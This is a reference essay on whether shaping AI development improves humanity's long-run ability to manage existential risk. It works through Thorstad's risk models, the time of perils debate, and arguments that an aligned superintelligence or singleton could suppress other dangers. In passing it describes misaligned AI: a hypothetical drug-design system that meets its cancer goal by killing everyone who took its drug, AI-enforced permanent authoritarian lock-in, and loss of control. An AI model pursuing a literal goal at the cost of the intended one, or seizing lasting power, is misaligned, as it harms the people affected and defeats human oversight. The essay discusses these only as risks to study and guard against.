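# Does shaping the development of AI improve humanity's ability to manage risk in the long run?

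## What do "shaping AI" and "long-run risk management" mean?

Shaping AI means trying to change how people build, govern and use artificial intelligence (AI) so that its effects are better. It includes technical safety research, regulation, and decisions about which systems to develop first. Long-run risk management is a lasting ability to foresee, prevent and survive many kinds of danger, including ones nobody has yet identified. Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival disagree about whether shaping AI would bring about that ability. Some think well-made AI could help humanity get through every later danger. Others think AI is itself the largest danger, and that making it safe would only remove a problem AI had created.

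People disagree partly about facts, above all what AI will be able to do, and partly about what should count as getting better at managing risk. We need to define the terms before we can address the second disagreement.

### Kinds of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard meaning. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorted such outcomes into four classes. Humanity may die out early, for example from an asteroid impact. It may survive but never reach the level of technology open to it. It may reach that level in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. In an interview with Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples in which people survive: a collapse that leaves humanity foraging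 forever in a wrecked environment, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world and never loses power. A disaster from which humanity eventually recovers is not existential, however many people it kills.

A figure for existential risk means little without a span of time. Period risk is the chance of existential catastrophe in one stretch, usually a century. Cumulative risk is the chance that such a catastrophe happens at least once over many periods. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, set out how the two relate. If the period risk is r in every century, the chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through N of them is (1 − r)^N, and the cumulative risk is the remainder:

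cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

A period risk of 1% per century compounds to a cumulative risk of about 63% over a hundred centuries. At 0.1% per century, the cumulative risk is a little under 10%. Thorstad notes that many writers in the field put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. If it stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving another thousand years.

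Some of those writers expect existential risk to fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, it is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. This might happen if humanity survived inventing a few dangerous technologies and had no comparable ones left to invent. Ord holds a view of this sort, and told Fitch that the present is probably the most dangerous period humanity will ever face.

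Background risk is the existential risk from all sources that an intervention does not affect. Thorstad divides each century's total risk, r, into a biological part, b, and a part from all other sources, n. If b is 1% and n is 19%, a perfect biosecurity programme would reduce the total from 20% to 19%, and the remaining 19% would be background risk.

Risks also differ in how they depend on time. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as holding nuclear arsenals. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid impact, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it can happen. A transition risk, also called a step risk, is one that humanity runs once, when a new technology arrives. Its size does not generally grow with the length of the transition. The arrival of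 advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example. The distinction between state and transition risks seems to go back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### Shaping AI

The phrase "positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence" comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In a 2017 profile, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin argued that machines might surpass human intelligence this century, with very good or very bad results. Wiblin counted only fewer than 100 people working to improve the odds, with about $9 million to spend that year.

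The phrase "shaping AI" covered both the benefits and the danger from the start. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (July 2017) interviewed Amodei, a safety researcher at the AI laboratory OpenAI, and pointed listeners to 80,000 Hours' guide to "positively shaping" AI. In making the case for this work, Amodei said that human intelligence produced sanitation, flight and medicine, so a machine that matched or exceeded it would produce more such advances and might in time end disease and war. He added that the machine could also go badly wrong, and that people could work to make that less likely.

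Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligent system would outdo the best virologists at virology and the best diplomats at negotiation. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's top players of the board game Go in 2016, was not superintelligent because it could only play Go.

Aligned AI reliably pursues the aims its makers or users intend. Wiblin illustrated misaligned AI with a hypothetical drug company that gives its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. They design a popular preventive drug that, years later, kills everyone who took it, before any of them can grow old enough to develop the disease. This achieves the stated goal, whereas an aligned system would have achieved the one the company had in mind. Aligned AI can still have bad aims, because the people who set them may want something terrible.

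*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) brought the phrase into academic philosophy. It gives positively shaping the development of superintelligence as an example of an action whose effects would not fade over the centuries. The argument rests on persistent states, which are conditions that tend to last a very long time once the world enters them. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021), which gives a shorter version of the argument, compares the world to a golf ball on a windy green that rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole and stays there. The hole represents a persistent state. Extinction is one such state, and rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, since software does not age and can copy itself without limit.

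Lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power that becomes very hard to reverse. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who obtains superintelligence before anyone else, uses it to crush all opposition, and eventually hands control to an AI successor with the same ideology. That AI would be perfectly aligned with the leader. The regime would also be a singleton, which is a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. A democratic world government with a monopoly on force would be a singleton too.

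This philosophical case credits AI work with a fairly narrow benefit. Greaves and MacAskill assume a deliberately low 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1% of that risk, which cuts existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. Their estimate excludes anything a well-made AI might do about pandemics or war. Greaves and colleagues list guiding AI development as one way to improve the long-term future, alongside reducing extinction risk, preventing climate change, improving institutions and saving money for later use.

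80,000 Hours has since shifted its wording from shaping AI towards preventing harm. 80,000 Hours (2020) described helping to "positively shape" AI as perhaps one of the best ways to have a lasting effect on the long-term future. Two years later, it published a much longer profile, Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), whose title mentions only the harm. The field has grown in the meantime, and 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

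Most of the technical work is safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, groups this research under four headings. Risk assessment measures what a system can do, such as how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Development covers building systems that behave as specified, including attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download. Control means monitoring systems in use and stopping them when necessary. Casper and Mindermann added the fourth heading, societal resilience, in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It includes measures such as responding to incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

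Regulation and policy are another part of the effort. Governments can require developers to test models before release or to report serious incidents. Policy researchers also study how to keep countries and companies from racing each other. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) summarises a chapter in which the AI researcher Amanda Askell counts such collective action problems as part of safety work, since they can undermine the rest of it. Policy work can also backfire, and Wiblin warned that telling governments how much strategic advantage AI would give them may start the arms race it was meant to prevent.

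People can also choose what to build first. Differential development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it. Cybersecurity is a current example. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and Casper and Mindermann prioritise tools that favour defenders and let them repair flaws faster. The dangerous capability may still arrive, but differential development changes whether the defences arrive before it.

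### Removing a hazard and managing risk

In AI policy, "risk management" usually means managing the risks of AI. For example, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends practices such as evaluating dangerous capabilities and collecting incident reports. Long-run risk management covers everything that could ruin humanity's future, and AI is one of many such risks. Ord calls its goal existential security, and explained to Fitch that this means both avoiding the current risks and setting up lasting safeguards.

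Hazard removal lowers one particular danger without improving the ability to handle others. If the nuclear powers sign a treaty and scrap a particular type of missile, they remove the danger from that missile, but the danger from influenza, or from a weapon invented ten years later, stays the same. A disease-surveillance network, by contrast, improves the ability to handle other dangers too. Governments link their hospitals and laboratories to collect reports of unusual illness and identify the cause. Even if they set up the network in response to one strain of influenza, it will also detect a different strain, a leak from a laboratory, or a pathogen that no one has seen before.

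Most real measures fall between the two, so this reference uses three tests of its own to sort them.

Breadth is the extent to which a measure also helps against other dangers. The surveillance network helps against most biological threats but not against asteroids. The treaty has a little breadth, since inspectors who have learned to verify one ban may find the next one easier. Removing one danger can sometimes reduce a surprising number of others. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century, because such a war makes many other disasters more likely.

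Durability is how long a measure's help lasts. The treaty's help may last longer than the surveillance network's. A finance ministry can close the network in a single budget, whereas a country that has destroyed its missiles and the factories that made them needs years to get them back. A broad measure can also be short-lived. A year's store of food would carry a population through a volcanic winter, a war or a crop disease, but it would be used up in the process.

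A measure's net effect is the change in total risk, including any risks the measure creates. For example, a disease surveillance network needs laboratories that keep dangerous samples, and samples can escape. If escapes add more risk than the network removes, humanity is in more danger than before, despite its new ability.

To illustrate how the tests interact, suppose total risk is 10% per century, and one weapon accounts for 2 percentage points of that. A treaty that abolishes the weapon would lower the total to 8% for as long as the treaty holds. A programme that cuts every source of risk by a quarter would lower it to 7.5%, and would also reduce risks that appear later. But if the programme itself adds 3 points, the total would be 10.5%, which is higher than with no programme at all.

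The net effect on risk depends on whether the comparison is with a world where advanced AI arrives and nobody has tried to shape it, or a world where it never arrives. Safety research could easily lower risk compared with the first world while AI, even with that research, raised it compared with the second.

A measure counts as long-run risk management only if it passes all three tests. A measure that fails can still be valuable, since removing a single hazard can be worth more than any general improvement if the hazard is large enough.

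### An exception for AI

In a 2020 essay, Michael Dickens asked how humanity could keep existential risk low beyond the present century, and suspected that most current work would not help. Dickens argued that nuclear disarmament treaties probably reduce risk, but that treaties break down and the benefit of most such efforts will shrink over a few decades. Dickens held this view with only about 60% confidence, based more on intuition than evidence, and looked to political institutions built for the long term as a more permanent remedy. Dickens mentioned AI in only one parenthetical sentence, allowing that AI safety might be an exception if one can expect a friendly AI to "minimize all-cause existential risk".

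"All-cause" is a term from medicine. A trial that measures all-cause mortality counts every death, so a drug that prevents fatal heart attacks but causes as many fatal strokes shows no benefit. Reducing all-cause existential risk is a demanding standard, because the AI would have to lower the total risk and not merely stay harmless itself.

The sentence also moves quickly from AI safety, which is work people do now, to a friendly AI, which is a machine that work might one day produce. For the exception to hold, the work must succeed, and the machine must then have both the ability and the authority to act against dangers of every kind for as long as they last. Someone who finds all of this likely will see AI safety as one of the few ways to lower existential risk permanently, while someone who doubts it will see AI as a dangerous new technology that requires great effort just to keep people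 as safe as they were before it.

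## Why does it matter whether a reduction in risk lasts?

People usually argue for working on existential risk by multiplying a small reduction in its probability by the value of a very large future. In a well-known 2013 example, Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That would mean about 10^16 more human lives, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million of them. Thorstad objects that this treats survival over the whole billion years as a single probability that people can adjust today. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million. Preventing a catastrophe this century does not reduce the risk in later centuries, so its value depends on how long humanity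 would go on to survive.

### A world with constant risk

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works this out with a simple model taken from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model rests on three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The period risk, r, is the same in every century. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. Humanity gets through i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, and the expected value of the future is the sum over all centuries:

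v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a period risk of 20%, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose people cut the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, for this century only. The chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. Survival brings v for this century and another 4v, on average, for the centuries after it, so the cut is worth 2% of 5v, which is 0.1v. More generally, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the initial risk. A higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the expected future after survival, and the two effects cancel exactly.

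If the same cut is permanent, the risk is 18% in every century and the future is worth about 4.56v. The gain is 0.56v, more than five times the gain from the temporary cut but still less than the value of one century. The general formula for a permanent cut is f/(1 − f) × v/r. For a large gain, the cut has to be deep as well as permanent:

| Period risk (20% if nobody acts) | Value of the future | Gain |
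|---|---|---|
| 18% this century, then 20% | 4.1v | 0.1v |
| 0% this century, then 20% | 5v | 1v |
| 18% in every century | 4.56v | 0.56v |
| 2% in every century | 49v | 45v |
| 0.1% in every century | 999v | 995v |

Removing all risk for several centuries adds much less value than permanently reducing it to a very low level. Ten centuries without risk, followed by a return to 20% per century, would add 10v. An institution that protected humanity completely for a thousand years and then collapsed would therefore be worth about a hundredth as much as a permanent fall to 0.1%.

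These results are awkward for people who think that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when risk is high. Reducing this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if the period risk is 20%, and a hundred times as much if it is 0.2%. Thorstad notes that many people in this debate may have been supporting their opponents' case, since campaigners stress how high the risk is and sceptics reply that it is low.

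Later centuries could be worth more than this one if more people are alive and they live better. Thorstad also considers the case where a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries from now. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5v if the risk is a constant 20% per century, and 49,950v if it is 0.2%. Growth raises both values, but it raises the second far more, so a high constant risk limits the value of the cut even more than it does without growth. Growth is also not assured. *Three mistakes* cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman.

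The model's assumption that every existential catastrophe is an extinction matters more for AI. A permanent world dictatorship that abolished war and disease would score very well because it would keep humanity alive, even though it would itself be an existential catastrophe. The numbers measure the value of survival only if survivors have lives and institutions worth preserving.

### Removing one danger among many

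Most safety work deals with one danger at a time, and background risk lowers its value in much the same way. Thorstad shows how much by reworking a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the most-cited one on biosecurity and existential risk. They imagined a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years, which puts 10^16 years of life at stake, and they estimated the risk in three ways. The cost per expected life-year saved was low enough to look like good value to governments, many of which will pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life.

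Their calculation left out everything else that could kill humanity during the million years. Thorstad put it back by setting the total period risk at r = 20%, with b standing for the biological part. If the programme lowers biological risk by 1% in every century, it saves this many life-years on average:

10^12 × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)]

The 10^12 is the number of life-years in one century. Since b is tiny compared with r, the denominator is close to r². If the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century, the denominator is r, which gives fewer life-years because r is less than one. The table shows the lowest cost per life-year under each of the three estimates of biological risk.

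| Biological catastrophes per century | Original estimate | With 20% total risk, permanent cut | With 20% total risk, one-century cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.00008 | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |
| 0.00014 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |

These are the most favourable figures, and the least favourable is $3.1 million per life-year. For comparison, Thorstad takes $100 per life-year as a rough price for the best global health charities, based on work by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The biosecurity programme costs less than that in one row if its effect is permanent, and in no row if the effect lasts a century.

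Background risk raises the cost about 400-fold, whereas limiting the reduction to one century raises it only about fivefold more. The second figure depends on the level of background risk, because making a reduction permanent multiplies its value by roughly 1/r, where r is the total risk per century. That is a factor of five when the total risk is 20%, and a factor of 100 when it is 1%. When other risks are high, it makes little difference whether protection against one danger would last for a million years, because humanity would probably not survive to benefit. Permanent protection against one danger is therefore most valuable when something else reduces the other risks.

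These estimates assume that the 20% risk continues for 10,000 centuries. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six and expects it to fall long before those 10,000 centuries are over.

### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and gains the power to destroy itself. Some species limit what they do and survive this period, and the others die out. In *High risk, low reward*, a revised version of the 2022 paper, Thorstad argues that this hypothesis is the best way to reconcile the claim that risk is high now with the claim that reducing it is very valuable.

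To model the hypothesis, suppose that the period risk is r for the next N centuries, and that it then drops to a lower level, s, for good. Reaching the safe period is worth V = v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous centuries, which cannot exceed fv. The part after it is the gain from reaching safety, where fr is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, and V is what humanity gains at the end. The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, starting from 20%.

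| Later period risk | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the perilous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16v, which is 160 times its value under constant risk. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth 0.1v, the same as under constant risk. The values differ because, at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty.

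Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and will probably live a long and happy life if she survives, so she has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. The other faces it for a year. He will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the days he has.

A reduction in present risk therefore has enormous value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the later risk is 1% per century, the reduction is worth only 1.6v, even with a short perilous period. Thorstad doubts that both conditions will hold. People who think risk is high generally blame new technology, and later technology will be more powerful, so they need to explain why it would be less dangerous.

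Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united and more patient. Thorstad replies that greater unity would have only a limited effect. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a single actor responsible for everyone would look after at most twenty times as many people as each of those countries does now. Its reasons to prevent extinction would be at most twenty times as strong, while the risk would have to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. As for patience, voters might well reject a government that cared much more about the distant future than they did.

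Others hope to escape the danger by settling space. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 for the coming century. Most of his one-in-six estimate of total risk comes from human activity, above all engineered pandemics and AI. A few colonists on Mars probably could not stop a superintelligent system that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around other stars might be far enough away to be protected, but only after many thousands of years. Thorstad is also unpersuaded by an economic argument that societies buy more safety as they grow richer.

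The hypothesis could still be true despite these replies. Each reply shows that one proposed route to safety is too weak or too slow on its own, but several weak routes might be enough together. Thorstad has also softened his verdict, from calling the hypothesis "probably false" in the 2022 paper to calling the arguments for it "inconclusive" in the revised version.

Neither verdict takes account of AI. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says answering it would raise too many questions for one paper. In a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, he again excludes AI, claiming only that the arguments "which do not appeal to AI" are too weak. His papers therefore show how much depends on a lasting fall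 in risk, but they don't show that AI could not bring one about.

### Uncertainty about future risk

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI and existential risk, gave one of the main replies in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the same forum. The essay argues that old threats persist, people keep creating new ones, and the means of destruction become easier to obtain, and it therefore estimates that humanity will last about another 8,200 years.

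Shulman thinks it quite likely that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop epidemics, and local production would help damaged economies recover. Aligned AI could also be used to defend against misaligned AI and to enforce treaties. He puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50%, and the risk after that at about one in a million per century, leaving aside the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that someone might switch off.

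If Shulman is right about the later risk, and the peril lasts two centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000v. Another commenter doubted that aligned AI could hold off misaligned AI so reliably, and thought this danger alone might carry a risk of 1% to 5% per century. At 5%, the same cut is worth about 0.3v. Neither estimate of the later risk is based on measurement, and the cut is worth nearly 50,000 times as much under Shulman's estimate as it is at 5%.

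Shulman argues that using an average risk would be a mistake, and cites a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Economists use a discount rate to reduce the value they assign to later benefits, and the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy those benefits reduces their value in the same way. Weitzman showed that someone who is unsure of the right rate should discount the very distant future at close to the lowest rate they consider plausible.

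Suppose there is an even chance that the period risk is 20% forever or 0.1% forever. The future is then worth either 4v or 999v, which averages about 500v, whereas a constant risk of 10%, roughly the average of the two risks, would make it worth only 9v. Nearly all the value comes from the low-risk possibility. The chance that people still exist after 20 centuries is about 1% in a high-risk world and 98% in a low-risk world. Anyone alive by then should be almost sure that they live in the low-risk world, and should put the risk of the next century at about 0.3%.

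Weitzman's result has been controversial. A commenter on the same essay pointed out that the economist Christian Gollier had derived the opposite conclusion in 2004 by comparing the value of investments at a future date instead of today. Most economists who have written on this puzzle since accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though for different reasons. The puzzle does not seem to undermine the argument about extinction, because that argument averages the chance that humanity survives, and averaging a probability over rival hypotheses follows the ordinary rules of probability.

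A more important limit to Weitzman's argument is that uncertainty about the level of risk raises the expected value of the future but does not always raise the value of reducing risk. In the example, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v whether the risk is 20% forever or 0.1% forever, so being unsure which is true does not change the value of the cut. A permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56v in the high-risk world and 111v in the low-risk world, an average of about 56v. Uncertainty about a constant risk is therefore a strong reason to prefer reductions that last.

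A temporary reduction gains value in the same way only if the uncertainty is about whether a high present risk will later fall. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to two centuries of peril followed by Shulman's one-in-a-million risk per century, and a 90% chance to a risk of 20% per century forever. The 10% cut is then worth about 1,600v. With only a 1% chance of eventual safety, it is still worth about 160v. The value falls in proportion to the chance of safety, so a critic who wants to reduce it to v or less must be extremely confident that safety will never come. Shulman told the essay's author that he found this quite implausible, since the argument needed well over 99% confidence.

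*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point about smaller differences. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. It also compares two economists' estimates of the yearly risk of extinction. Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng thought was at least ten times too high. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it would last 10,000. Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018%, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

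Another reply starts from the fact that the risk in any future century matters only if humanity has survived until then. In comments on the forum, Dan Keys argues that this makes a constant risk implausible, because worlds that last for 79 centuries are mostly worlds in which the risk was low all along. Keys gives the example of a risk that is the same in every century but completely unknown, so that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The chance of extinction is then 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, and 1/(n + 1) in the nth if it survives all the earlier ones. Humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving 100 centuries, compared with less than one in 10^30 if the risk were known to be 50% in every century.

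Thorstad replied to Keys that a sharply falling risk resembles a time of perils, and that anyone who expects risk to fall must explain why it would do so while technology, the supposed cause of the danger, advances so quickly. In Keys's example, though, the actual risk is constant. People's estimate of it falls because each century they survive is evidence that the world was probably safer than they had feared. The estimate can fall without any new technology or institution, but only for someone who thinks at the outset that a low-risk world is a real possibility. Someone certain that the risk is between 15% and 25% in every century would learn almost nothing useful from surviving a few of them. And because the actual risk is constant, temporarily cutting it by a fraction f is still worth only fv.

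In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) used the reply from uncertainty against *Three mistakes*. If there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and only a 10% chance that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, would avoid the others before risk gets that low, then the value of preventing the first catastrophe falls by a factor of about 100. But some estimates of the future population are as high as 10^52 people, and a factor of 100 hardly matters compared with a number that large.

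The calculation assumes that preventing one catastrophe gives humanity a real chance of reaching the safe period. A commenter on Shulman's thread considered an intervention that only postpones extinction by one second. In a world of ten billion people, it would add 317 years of human life in total. However long the future could be, its length adds nothing to the value of work that cannot change humanity's chance of reaching it.

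### What the dispute implies for AI

A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* noticed that the reply changes the argument for working on existential risk. The original argument was that people should make a dangerous technology safer because it might kill everyone. The new one adds the premise that some technology, used well, could reduce the risk from all the others to almost nothing. The commenter thought this premise would put off many funders, and anyone who does not believe in superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog does rely on it, naming very advanced AI as the technology that might all but rule out extinction for billions of years.

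The simple model can show how much the premise matters. Suppose that the risk this century is 20%, half from the arrival of advanced AI and half from everything else. The AI half is a transition risk that humanity faces once, while the other 10% returns every century. The future is then worth 8v. If safety researchers remove the whole AI risk and nothing else changes, the future is worth 9v, so halving this century's risk adds the value of one century.

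Now suppose that the same work produces an AI that reduces all other risks to 0.1% from the next century onwards. The future is then worth 900v, a gain of 892v. Almost all of this gain comes from the AI's reduction of other risks.

Safety work can also be worth a great deal if something other than AI reduces the other dangers. Suppose better institutions or medicine were going to lower the other risks to 0.1% per century, starting next century. The future would then be worth 800v without the safety work and 900v with it. That gain of 100v is a hundred times the gain in the world where the other risks never fall. Someone who expects humanity to become safe by other means can therefore think AI safety is enormously important without believing that AI will protect people from other dangers.

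Much of the case that shaping AI has astronomical value therefore depends on whether something can permanently lower existential risk. AI is only one candidate, and it could create a lasting risk of its own. If a protective AI kept every other risk at zero, but the risk of losing control of it or of a hostile rival stayed at 1% per century, the future in this example would be worth 90v instead of 900v. At 5% per century, it would be worth 18v.

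## How could advanced AI reduce dangers other than its own?

The idea that AI could protect humanity from other dangers is older than the dispute about Thorstad's model. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early statement of it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose benevolent aims would stay the same as it improved itself. He thought success with Friendly AI should help to solve nearly any other problem.

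### Intelligence and authority

Part of Yudkowsky's case was that defence is usually harder than attack. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. If defenders need more sophisticated technology than attackers, an AI much better than people at inventing things could help them.

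A mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would fit about 19,000 years of thinking into a week. Yudkowsky imagined such an AI working out how proteins fold, ordering custom-made ones, and using them to build nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things from individual atoms. With that machinery and good aims, he argued, it could solve any problem that moving atoms or thinking creatively can solve. Full control over living cells, for example, would let it deal with cancer and many other diseases together.

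He admitted that the one-week timetable was guesswork. His argument can do without it, as long as the same ability works against many dangers.

Yudkowsky also sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single group refuses to take part, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a local strategy needs only one capable and well-funded team. A worldwide ban on a dangerous technology tends to require unanimity. Building Friendly AI could be a local strategy if the first AI to reach some threshold of ability could decide what happened afterwards. One team's success would then remove the need for everyone to agree permanently, but that team would have to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone less careful finished.

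Yudkowsky has since become much better known for warning about the dangers of AI itself. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would have both a reason and the means to kill everyone. This is compatible with the 2008 claim about what a friendly superintelligence could do, because the book is about what people would get if they built one.

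In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that superintelligence could reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of nanotechnology in war. He listed weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power among its likely inventions. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) discussed dangers that persist even when everyone knows the remedy. In an arms race, for example, all the countries might be safer if they all disarmed, but none dares to go first. He argued that any singleton could solve problems of this kind, even a machine that people hardly noticed because it enforced only a few background rules.

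In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that a singleton with quite modest abilities might be able to survive and eventually spread through much of the reachable universe, if it was patient, took existential risk seriously and had no rivals. He thought that early humans with stone tools might already have had such abilities. On this view, humanity lacks coordination and patience more than it lacks intelligence, so an AI that only invented things would leave the main problem unsolved.

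### The argument in five premises

Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report by David Rhys Bernard, describes the case for AI work as a chain that runs from aligned AI, through a civilisation robust to later threats, to a very long and valuable future. The part about protection needs at least five premises:

1. People will build AI that is far better than humans at research, engineering and planning.
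2. The AI will be aligned, and the people who direct it will want to protect humanity.
3. The AI will find a workable defence against each major danger, or help people to find one.
4. Someone will put those defences in place wherever they are needed.
5. The defences will keep working, and will cover dangers that appear later, including those from newer AI.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. At 50% each, the figure is 3%. By the previous section's calculations, even a 3% chance could make AI safety extremely valuable if the final level of risk were low enough.

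The first premise is a forecast about technology, and many AI researchers now expect superintelligence. The second can fail in two ways that Bostrom described in 2003. The makers might build a system that serves only themselves, or they might mean well but specify its goals incorrectly. Either failure would undermine the rest of the argument. But alignment is not the only thing worth working on, as a commenter called finm pointed out in a discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An aligned system could still lack a good defence against some danger, or lack permission to use it, so the remaining premises need their own support.

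### Defences against particular dangers

Shulman's comment on *The discount rate is not zero* gives the most useful list of possible defences, which the EA Forum's reference entry *Time of perils* reproduces as seven points. Only two of them mention AI. The other five rely on wealth and on technologies that people might develop without AI, though advanced AI could bring them sooner.

The table groups Shulman's defences by danger and adds faster research, which other writers emphasise.

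| Danger | Proposed defence | Does it need superintelligence? | Does it need a single controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered or natural disease | Detection, barriers and sterilisation | No | No |
| Famine after a war or natural disaster | Wealth and food production that can survive the shock | No | No |
| Industrial collapse | Cheap local production | Probably not | No |
| Destruction of one inhabited place | Settlements in space | No | No |
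| War with weapons of mass destruction | AI systems that enforce treaties | Perhaps not | Yes, or something close to one |
| Misaligned AI | Aligned AI that stops it | Yes, if the misaligned AI is superintelligent | Yes, if one failure would be fatal |
| Dangers not yet known | Much faster research | Not necessarily | Only if the remedy requires everyone to comply |

In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, Shulman (2020) argues that DNA sequencing, physical barriers, sterilisation and robotics could one day allow any new pathogen to be contained immediately. A sequencer reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody has seen before. Filters and sterilising lamps work even if nobody knows which germ is in the air. These tools are of little use to someone making a weapon, and countries can install them before an attack.

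*The four pillars*, an essay on biodefence, shows why such general defences matter. Soviet weapons scientists tried to create hybrids of smallpox and Ebola, and worked on a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotic. Nobody can stockpile a drug for every possible weapon, so the essay recommends protective equipment, sterilised buildings, early warning that does not depend on knowing the pathogen, and rapid development of treatments.

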